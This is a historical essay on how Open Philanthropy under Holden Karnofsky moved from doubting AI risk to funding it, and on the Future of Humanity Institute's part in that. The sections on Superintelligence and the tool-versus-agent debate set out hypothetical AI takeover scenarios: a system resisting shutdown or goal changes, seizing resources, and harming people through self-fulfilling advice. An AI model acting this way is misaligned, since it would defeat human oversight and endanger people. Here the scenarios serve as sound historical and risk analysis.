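# Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the decision to prioritize AI risk

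## The funder, the institute and the terms of the question

Open Philanthropy, which has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is an American grantmaking organization that advises very wealthy donors on where their money will do the most good. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Between 2012 and 2016, the head of Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky, went from publicly doubting the case for AI risk to making AI risk one of the organization's priorities. "AI risk" here mainly means the chance that a very capable AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results. Open Philanthropy then became FHI's most important funder.

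### From GiveWell to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. GiveWell recommends charities with strong evidence, most of them working on health in poor countries. It ruled out whole fields in advance, and because it could not predict how much money a recommendation would bring in, it had to look for charities that could use almost any sum. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) promised a side project without these limits, open to any giving opportunity in any sector. The project started with about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million in pledges from donors.

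Much more money was likely to become available. In 2011 GiveWell met Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and planned to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes. By June 2012 the two organizations had agreed to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, wrote that they would share one list of priorities and one process for vetting requests, and that if they could not agree, each could use its own resources as it liked. He added that they had not yet needed this last provision.

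The project took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. "Open" referred both to the range of causes it would consider and to its habit of publishing its reasoning. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that the name was only a brand and that everyone working under it formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. The project became a separate company on 1 June 2017. So during the years in which Open Philanthropy decided to prioritize AI risk, it was a small staff inside GiveWell, working with one couple and their foundation, and had no legal existence of its own.

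Open Philanthropy's money came from the same source after it became independent. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that the new company would employ staff and recommend grants, which Good Ventures or a similar vehicle would pay. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organization worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It also kept ties with GiveWell after the split. Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's, according to GiveWell (2017), in a statement it has since updated.

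The organization dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019, by which time it had directed nearly $1 billion in grants. The total had passed $4 billion by mid-2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. Its latest name change marked a turn towards donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz.

### How Open Philanthropy chooses causes

Open Philanthropy uses "cause" to mean the field around one problem, such as preventing pandemics or reducing the suffering of farm animals. It regards the choice of cause as the most important decision a philanthropist makes. Its *Cause Selection* sets out three criteria for comparing causes. Importance depends on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and reducing the odds of a global catastrophe counts towards it. Neglectedness is the extent to which other funders, above all other large philanthropists, have left the problem alone. Tractability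 is whether a funder can see a way to contribute to real progress.

Staff first give a promising cause a shallow investigation, which means some background reading and conversations with a few experts. If the cause still looks good, they do a longer study with many more interviews, a review of the academic literature and sometimes a few trial grants. The organization looks for a specialist to run the programme only after this study, and it stays out of a field if it cannot find the right person.

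The criteria can conflict. A problem that no respected person takes seriously scores well on neglectedness, but it may be neglected because experts have examined it and found nothing there. A scoring scheme cannot determine whether this is the case, so someone has to judge. Open Philanthropy has been unusually explicit about who makes such judgments and how much error it will accept.

Open Philanthropy calls this policy hits-based giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Open Philanthropy would regard them as equally good because their expected value is the same. It would even back work more than 90% likely to fail if the possible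 gain were large enough. Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. He conceded in a footnote that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since few people write histories of failed bets.

In the same essay, Open Philanthropy gave up several rules that GiveWell's admirers might have expected it to keep. It would not require strong evidence before funding something or defer to expert opinion, though it would worry if no expert agreed with it. It also would not put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles. Karnofsky used himself as an example, since he belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and shared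 a house with people who had similar interests. He thought that barring his friends from giving advice or seeking grants would deprive him of some of the best ideas he was likely to hear. As safeguards, he offered disclosure to decision-makers, an active search for counterarguments, and advice from staff who had no such ties.

The essay also recommended keeping the number of decision-makers small, because a compromise among many people is usually defensible but seldom outstanding. In 2016 Tuna and Karnofsky both had to approve every grant recommendation. In the long term, Open Philanthropy aimed to leave decisions within each field to the staff member who knew it best. But Karnofsky wrote later that year, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that the organization had deliberately built its process for choosing between fields so that "key individuals (including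 myself) carry major weight". He compared this to hedge funds, where a change in how the leadership sees the world can change the whole strategy.

Open Philanthropy's reasons for taking up AI risk were therefore very largely Karnofsky's. He wrote a good deal about his reasoning, which makes the history easier to trace, but it also means that much of the evidence is his own recollection of how his views changed. The policy of openness also had limits, which he described himself. Staff wrote an internal case for each grant, and once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other staff "translated" that case into a version fit for the public. The published reasons for a grant are therefore not quite the ones the decision-makers read. In August 2017, a year before its largest grant to FHI, Open Philanthropy also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations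 it funded.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it went to Bostrom, enough to pay a few people for three years. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough repeats the institute's legend that Bostrom found himself next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but says the details are hazy after twenty years.

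Most of what follows comes from two histories of the institute, and neither source is disinterested. Sandberg, who wrote *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), was one of the institute's first researchers and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough is a journalist, but his article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy.

In its first years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs or technology to improve human abilities, rather than on AI. This was partly because the European Union would pay for enhancement research. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on some less relevant work to cover costs. Their interests gradually settled on technologies that might change the human condition, catastrophes that might end humanity, and how to reason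 about both with little evidence. FHI later called its broadest work macrostrategy, meaning research into which considerations matter most for humanity's long-run future.

FHI reached outsiders early, helping to start the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. Karnofsky enjoyed reading the blog, which was about rationality and from which the forum LessWrong later grew. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, which are dangers severe enough to threaten civilization worldwide. AI was one of several topics. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was already arguing that AI could be disastrous.

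FHI's turn to AI came from a book on existential risk in general that Bostrom began writing in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile, the institute wound down its work on enhancement, and in January 2011 it held its first conference devoted to AI, where an early manuscript of the book circulated. Sandberg dates the pivot to that event. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The institute had thus committed to AI at about the time GiveWell Labs opened, and well before Open Philanthropy had money to offer it.

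### Existential risk and "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's term "existential risk" unified FHI's work. *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A disaster does not qualify if recovery remains possible, which excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, however horrible both would be. A Nazi-style empire with no prospect of ending would qualify, even if humanity survived.

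Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" gives his case for putting such risks ahead of malaria or poverty. He argues that if our descendants spread to other stars, they could be so numerous that every year of delay in getting there forgoes an immense amount of happiness. On its own, this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom then compares delay with extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would remove a minute fraction of what the future could hold, whereas extinction would remove all of it. If the future lasted one billion years, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would be worth, in expectation, ten million years. No realistic acceleration of progress would gain nearly as much. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being should therefore care most about lowering existential risk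 and very little about speed.

Ough connects the paper with FHI's impatience at Oxford's paperwork, since inefficiency might look like a serious wrong to someone who believes in astronomical waste. Strictly, the argument supports that impatience only where the paperwork delays work on the risks themselves.

The argument applies the expected-value reasoning of hits-based giving to a far larger payoff, and it needs some strong premises. It gives the happiness of people who may never exist the same weight as that of people alive today. Those who think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody will reject this premise, though they still have the ordinary reason not to want everyone killed. The argument also relies on expected value where the probabilities are little better than guesses, and it assumes that somebody can lower the risk. Karnofsky first heard it in 2007 from acquaintances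 who stressed the particular importance of AI. By his later account, his biggest initial reservation was that MIRI, the main group then making the case about AI, had no impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise. He also thought its staff overrated their abilities, and he rejected the argument, common among its supporters, that even a tiny chance of success would make it the best charity.

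### Dates and disputed points

The table lists the events that matter for the rest of the history. It includes the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a separate non-profit that brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI risk.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford |
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld launch GiveWell; Karnofsky first hears the case for AI risk |
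| 2008 | FHI holds its conference on global catastrophic risks |
| 2009 | Bostrom begins the book that becomes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2011 | FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI |
| September 2011 | GiveWell announces GiveWell Labs |
| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his objections to MIRI; GiveWell and Good Ventures announce their partnership |
| January 2014 | Karnofsky's team begins a shallow investigation of AI risk |
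| 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears; in August GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project |
| January 2015 | FLI holds its conference on AI in Puerto Rico |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy helps to fund FLI's research grants, some of which go to FHI staff |
| 2016 | Karnofsky argues that AI risk is an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy makes a major grant to FHI and, in June, separates from GiveWell |
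| 2018 | Open Philanthropy makes a much larger grant to FHI |
| 2020 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | FHI's AI governance team leaves the university to become an independent organization |
| April 2024 | Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy; FHI closes on the 16th |

Hardly anyone disputes these dates, but people disagree about what connects them. One question is what changed the funder's mind. It may have been Bostrom's book and its reception, Open Philanthropy's own inquiries among AI researchers, or the effective altruists who had been making the case to Karnofsky since 2007. People also disagree about whether FHI, which had a mixture of funding sources until 2016, came to depend on Open Philanthropy, and whether any such dependence affected its research or its survival. It is also unclear who influenced whom. FHI's ideas circulated among Karnofsky's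 acquaintances long before he could fund them, but once he could, the funder had a say in which of those ideas were developed further.

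## Why Karnofsky first rejected the case for AI risk

Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, which he considered enormous. When he interviewed MIRI's staff in February 2011, Karnofsky (2011) agreed that an AI with the wrong goals would be an existential risk, and that building a safe one first would do astronomical good. But he doubted that MIRI's work made this good outcome more likely, and by May 2012 he thought it might increase the risk from AI.

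In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained to readers of LessWrong, many of whom supported MIRI, why he rejected the case for AI risk. He first restated MIRI's argument that within 20 to 100 years someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The AGI would probably have a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and would act to maximize it. It would be powerful enough to reshape the world, and most possible utility functions leave out nearly everything people value. MIRI concluded that researchers must work out beforehand how to give it a "Friendly" utility function. This is an early version of what Karnofsky later called the value alignment problem, the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue what people intend.

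### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's most original objection was that an AGI need not pursue goals at all. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it. He called software of this kind a tool. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the winning action itself. His argument runs as follows:

1. Practically all existing software, however clever, can run as a tool.
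2. Intelligence seems to involve scoring possible actions before taking any of them, so programmers could keep the scoring and leave out the execution.
3. An AGI could therefore probably run as a tool too.
4. A tool wants nothing and has no reason to deceive its users, who can inspect its reasoning and experiment with it.
5. Tools are therefore much safer than agents, and by laying the groundwork for agents MIRI was adding to the danger.

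Karnofsky admitted he was not highly confident in the second step. He also thought a tool AGI might help people solve the Friendliness problem so quickly that all earlier work on it would become pointless.

The argument came out of Karnofsky's exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to MIRI (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky sketched his tool in a few lines of code, as a loop that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each action and reports the one with the highest score. Tallinn answered that one trivial addition would turn such a program into an agent. The addition was a "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the next action and then carries it out. He imagined one querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that this would probably work and that his tool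 would be enormously dangerous. But he thought the danger came from greedy or malicious owners, who would have no use for a theory of Friendliness anyway.

Yudkowsky replied to the post in June 2012. Against the first step, he pointed out that a lot of software, such as trading programs, factory robots and a car's stability control, acts without asking anyone. He mainly disputed the fourth step. A programmer would have to turn the harmless-sounding instruction "report the best plan" into mathematics. No planner can examine every possible action, so what it finds depends on how it searches. It also needs a model of what the user wants, and a way to explain plans that the user may be unable to check. If its designers reward it for forecasts that come true, it may favour self-fulfilling ones. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of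 a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. His death makes the forecast true and ends the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky concluded that a tool would need the same specialists as an agent. LessWrong's *Tool AI* also records his point that few leading thinkers about AGI had proposed tools, so MIRI had hardly been negligent in not discussing them. In a comment beneath *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he allowed that there might be some difference in safety between the two designs, so his reply weakened the fourth step without overturning it.

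In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay that draws on machine-learning research from after 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern conceded more but raised a stronger objection. Even if tools are possible and fairly safe, Gwern argued, people will replace them with agents, because a human who must approve each action slows everything down. If approval takes half the time, better software can at most double the system's speed. Gwern added that systems learn better when they choose their own data and experiments. An agent can always turn itself into a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should at least match the best tool.

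Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He thought that anyone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would also ignore Friendliness theory, because using it would slow the project down. That may be true of reckless programmers, but it does not apply to an ordinary company that builds self-driving cars because its customers want them.

### Plans that nobody can test

Karnofsky next supposed that MIRI had built an AGI and had what it believed was a proof of Friendliness, checked by a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have written down their values wrongly, failed to see where correctly written values would lead, or given the AGI a faulty picture of the world. On MIRI's own account, a small error of any of these kinds would be fatal, and there would be no trial run.

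This came from a general view that he described in his 2016 retrospective for Open Philanthropy. He believed that any one person's reasoning is extremely unreliable, and that good ideas come from trying something, seeing how it goes, adjusting it and trying again. He thought that complex plans without this kind of feedback usually fail, and that MIRI's plan was complex and allowed only one attempt. He suspected most charities and ambitious foundations of the same weakness, and GiveWell was his attempt to correct it.

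Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, agreed that Friendliness was very hard. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) argued that this objection depended on Karnofsky's objection about tools. If no safer design exists, he argued, a modest reduction in the risk is the most anyone can offer, and MIRI had never promised more. This seems right. AGI is more worrying the harder it is to make safe, so the objection counts against MIRI's remedy but doesn't reduce the risk. Yudkowsky disputed the figure of 90%. He argued that human values are complicated but only finitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something.

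Karnofsky also doubted that anyone could foresee which theory would be useful. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or irrelevant. He had told Tallinn on a call that MIRI's work was like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and took a similar view. When Tallinn compared the task to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that their efforts would set it off.

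Muehlhauser answered that the case for concern did not depend on MIRI's particular scenario. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but might not do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds but might take a long time. A MIRI team would also study which research was likely to stay relevant. This met the objection by making MIRI's mission much broader. Karnofsky replied that donors need far more confidence in the people behind a broad mission than in those behind a narrow one, which can be checked against its results, and he lacked that confidence.

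### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Many of MIRI's supporters fell back on the argument that even a tiny chance of success made it the best charity. Karnofsky called this "Pascal's mugging", MIRI's own term for a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. If you multiply the harm by any probability above zero, you seem obliged to pay.

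Karnofsky had argued in his 2011 essay *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* that an estimate based on guesses is only weak evidence, so a donor should combine it with a prior, the donor's existing belief about how much good such projects do.

Suppose the good done by projects of some kind follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. Someone estimates that a new project will do X units of good, and the error in that estimate also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of X. Combining the two gives an estimate of X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 unit is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 units about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 units about 0.001. Larger claims should therefore move the donor less, unless the evidence for them is also better.

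The argument's weak point is its choice of prior. A bell curve assigns enormous payoffs almost no probability from the start. If their probability instead falls more slowly than their size grows, the vast stakes again dominate the expected value, and a donor cannot choose between these priors by mathematics alone.

MIRI agreed with the conclusion. Its staff had told Karnofsky in 2011 that others might use the argument on their behalf but that they did not use it themselves, and Muehlhauser repeated that he thought the probability of a large impact was not tiny. The objection therefore applied to MIRI's supporters but not to MIRI's own case. Karnofsky acknowledged this in the 2012 post, though he later admitted that for some time he had seen the issue as his main disagreement with most of those supporters. By 2016 he accepted that the key staff of both MIRI and FHI generally argued from probabilities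 of at least 1% or 10%.

### MIRI as an organization

About half of the 2012 post concerned MIRI's competence. MIRI wanted to solve an extraordinarily difficult problem, and Karnofsky saw no achievement that suggested its staff were the right people to solve it. They had few publications and spent much of their time on blog posts and training in rationality. He thought their belief that they were unusually rational made it too easy for them to dismiss people who disagreed. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from MIRI, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky had urged MIRI to test itself by producing something outsiders could recognize as impressive, such as better speech recognition. MIRI's staff replied that publishing generally useful advances might help someone else build an unsafe AGI first.

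MIRI conceded most of Karnofsky's other criticisms. Muehlhauser, who had taken over in November 2011, listed recent improvements, including a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a donor database and proper control of the bank accounts, and remarked that much of this was standard advice from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had the ability to run the organization and had known it. These admissions improved Karnofsky's opinion of MIRI, but they also confirmed that his criticisms had been fair. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later use, and said that GiveWell Labs would investigate the field.

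### The same doubts about FHI

Several of these criticisms also applied to FHI. MIRI had cited a 2012 paper by FHI's Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on the dangers of an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. Karnofsky objected that the three researchers also assumed such a system would be an agent locked in a box.

Karnofsky distrusted the sweeping conclusions this circle drew from simple logic. His example was "Astronomical Waste", which reached one in about five pages. When he tried such arguments on friends, they generally found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He saw little sign that anyone had investigated whether realistic threats of extinction existed, or whether governments were already dealing with them. Commenting on Muehlhauser's reply, he rejected Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should dominate any impersonal concern for humanity. In January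 2014 he still preferred the wider category of global catastrophic risks, which he said was the right thing to be interested in (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014).

Karnofsky's complaints about MIRI's management applied less easily to FHI. Muehlhauser contrasted MIRI with FHI, which had Oxford's name and many peer-reviewed papers. But Karnofsky was waiting to hear from people who understood AI. Bostrom was a philosopher, and Karnofsky had told MIRI that publications in philosophy were of questionable relevance.

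### The missing experts

In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the most important question for him had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had doubted MIRI's assumption about agents since 2007, but until about mid-2011 he gave that doubt little weight because he felt unqualified to judge. He relied on an inference from the experts' silence:

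1. The more important a subject is, the more likely it is that some community has real expertise in it.
2. MIRI's staff did not appear to be the experts on AI risk, and the people who did appear to be did not endorse MIRI's argument.
3. The likeliest explanation is that these experts had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them.
4. Strong counterarguments therefore probably existed, even if Karnofsky could not say what they were.

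This is a sensible rule for a layman. Someone who cannot find the flaw in a design for a perpetual motion machine can still reasonably doubt it because no physicist is investing in it. The rule also explains why the tool argument came to matter so much to him. Friends in technical fields found the idea of a tool intuitive, so he guessed that it was the experts' unspoken reason.

The third step is the weakest, because the experts might have been silent for other reasons. They might never have considered the question, or might have feared looking foolish. Muehlhauser also admitted that MIRI had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

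Some evidence against the inference was already available. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. That May, Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, had urged developers at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2012 that the leading AI textbook gave several pages to the subject. This evidence was not conclusive, since Tallinn had searched for only a few days, Looks was one person, and a textbook can discuss an idea without endorsing it. But each piece gave some indication of what experts thought, and none revealed the hidden counterarguments.

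Karnofsky could test his inference from AI researchers' silence by asking them whether they had thought about the risk. If they had not, their silence would be no evidence against the risk, and he could no longer presume that the tool argument explained their silence. His other objections were harder to test. No observation can settle how much weight to give a tiny probability, and only the arrival of AGI could show whether it would come as a tool or whether a proof of Friendliness would hold. Even if MIRI had all the failings he described, the danger could still be real.

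MIRI could not settle Karnofsky's objection about who was missing from the debate by argument, because the answer had to come from those people. He had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and MIRI sent him 13,940. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did. He began to meet more of those people after he moved to San Francisco in 2013.

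## The view that Superintelligence and its reception changed the decision

Karnofsky's friends in San Francisco who worked on AI told him that most of their colleagues had no interest in the problems that worried MIRI. Some avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, but few seemed to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. This made him less sure that experts were keeping strong counterarguments to themselves. In a September 2016 retrospective for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that the "most dramatic update" on whether experts had such counterarguments came from the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the general reaction to it.

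Karnofsky's account is the best evidence that FHI's work affected the decision, because he had the most say in it. But he was looking back about two years, and what he and his colleagues wrote in 2014 and early 2015 only partly supports his account.

### From chapter to bestseller

*Superintelligence* grew out of one chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk. As it developed, FHI's AGI study group discussed the drafts, and its members turned some of the ideas into separate papers. According to Sandberg, the institute also introduced AI researchers to the subject early. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's January 2011 conference. In September 2013, Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another conference that FHI hosted in Oxford. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and his opinion later mattered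 a good deal to Karnofsky.

*Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Sandberg credits it with helping to start a worldwide conversation about the future of AI.

### The book's argument

Bostrom begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in nearly every area, need not be curious, kind or modest just because we associate those qualities with wisdom. Bostrom thinks it would be technically easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one whose goal is human welfare, because nobody knows how to define human welfare for a machine.

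Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any final goal. It explains why even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might be dangerous. More computers would produce more digits, so the machine has a reason to acquire resources without limit. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean fewer digits. It might harm people to prevent this, or to use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

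How dangerous this is depends on how fast AI improves after reaching human level, a period Bostrom calls the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts decades, people can notice and correct bad behaviour, and no single system will necessarily get far ahead of its rivals. If it lasts days or months, the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to shape the future to suit its goals. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one but did not rule out a slow one. The first human-level machine might already need the most expensive supercomputers in existence, in which case its owners could not cheaply make it larger.

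Together, these claims suggest that the first superintelligence could quickly cause human extinction unless its makers take special care. Bostrom calls their task the control problem. They can try to limit what the system can do, for example by cutting it off from the world, or try to shape its goals. Limits may not hold against a system much cleverer than the people who impose them. Shaping its goals again raises the difficulty of writing down what people value.

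Russell has put part of this in mathematical terms. If a system optimizes an outcome that depends on many variables, but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values for even a slight gain. A factory manager rewarded only for output, with no penalty for pollution, will tolerate any amount of pollution that raises output, even while understanding that the neighbours dislike smoke. Similarly, the danger that Bostrom and Russell describe does not come from a machine misunderstanding its instructions. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the published result of Open Philanthropy's shallow investigation, illustrates this with two of Bostrom's examples. One AI turns the solar system into a computer to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Another, which manages a factory, turns the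 Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips.

Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though Bostrom put it more clearly and carefully. He had rejected MIRI's version two years earlier, so the book's arguments probably didn't persuade him by themselves.

### Open Philanthropy's view before the book

Karnofsky's team began its shallow investigation in January 2014. Staff already knew the arguments for concern, so they tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to them. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later copy of the same write-up, lists conversations with Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University on 19 February, Russell on 28 February and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University on 28 April.

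GiveWell's notes of the conversation with Russell matter for dating the change. Russell told its staff that nobody knew how to write a utility function for an AI without risking unacceptable decisions. Training the system with rewards would not avoid the problem, because someone would still have to define what earns a reward. He said Bostrom's paperclip argument applied to both methods. So more than four months before the book appeared, a leading AI researcher had privately told the funder that he shared the book's central worry.

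In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, from June 2014, Karnofsky's colleague Alexander Berger listed biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and AI, in that order, as the three causes he would choose within global catastrophic risk. He was not confident that AI belonged on the list. Most academic AI researchers seemed not to see powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them, but he hesitated because he had not seen credible researchers defend that view in a rigorous public assessment. He suggested paying for one, even if it concluded that the majority was right. If Open Philanthropy did take up AI risk, he expected it to spend less on it than on the other two causes.

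Karnofsky disagreed in a note in the same post. He saw AI as considerably more promising than Berger did, because the stakes could justify work with a fairly low chance of making a difference. The team was trying to find out whether so few people worked on the problem because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or despite a reasonable chance that action would help. Karnofsky guessed that there was such a chance, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

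He had therefore largely abandoned his 2012 inference from the experts' silence before *Superintelligence* went on sale. He may already have skimmed the book by then, but its reception came after he published his guess, so it could not have prompted the guess and at most turned it into a settled view.

### The prediction that failed

Karnofsky says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore *Superintelligence*, pan it, or both. If experts had good reasons for dismissing MIRI, a prominent book with the same message should have prompted them to state those reasons. He watched for this and, in his judgment, experts did not offer good reasons.

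Probability theory shows how this could change his view even though he had learned no new argument. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that he had put an 80% probability on the existence of strong hidden counterarguments. Suppose also that experts who had such counterarguments would fail to produce them in response to the book only 10% of the time, and that a reception like the one he saw had a 60% chance if none existed. The odds in favour of hidden counterarguments start at four to one. Multiplying them by 10/60 gives two to three, so the probability falls from 80% to 40%.

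The result depends heavily on whether the experts would have replied. If they would have kept their objections to themselves half the time, the 10% becomes 50%, and the probability falls only to about 77%. Karnofsky's inference works only if AI researchers were paying enough attention to the book for their failure to refute it to count as evidence, and busy engineers do not usually review books by philosophers.

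The evidence that *Superintelligence* and its reception changed the decision is mixed. Karnofsky mentioned praise from public figures, but public figures are not necessarily experts in AI, and some of the public alarm came before the book. John Brockman, editor of the online magazine Edge, attributed the debate he hosted in November 2014 partly to *Superintelligence* and partly to news reports about the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The report he cited dates from 21 June, before the book was published.

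Karnofsky also gave weight to Russell's agreement that there was a value alignment problem. Russell argued publicly that autumn, in the Edge debate, that concern about AI did not require proof of disaster, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which he already advised, described his contribution in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he recalled that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, already had a section called "What if we do succeed?" He called value alignment the most convincing argument for concern and illustrated it with Bostrom's paperclips. *Superintelligence* gave him a useful example and an occasion to speak, but he had been thinking about the subject long before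 it was published, and it was not what persuaded him.

Karnofsky's friends supplied better evidence. They told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues in AI and machine learning, so those colleagues could not already have had a refutation of them. This evidence is second-hand and comes from Karnofsky's own social circle, but unlike Hawking's opinion, it bears directly on his old assumption.

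He also noticed that no AI researcher responded to Bostrom with anything like the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents. He had assumed this distinction was the experts' unspoken reason for ignoring MIRI, but now it seemed that they had not been thinking about it. He concluded that it probably mattered less than he had thought. In August 2015, however, GiveWell still listed among its uncertainties the possibility that useful non-agents would arrive first and change the whole problem.

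### Puerto Rico and the March 2015 update

The reaction to the book did not immediately change Open Philanthropy's plans. *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 30 October 2014) still named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders among global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy was investigating AI and several other causes in less depth. The team then paused most of its work on AI when it learned that FLI was planning an AI conference, which it hoped would show where the arguments stood.

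The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Howie Lempel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, attended with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science who advised Open Philanthropy on science. Karnofsky relied on their reports. The organizers kept the press out, and nobody could publish what anyone else said without permission, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded Karnofsky.

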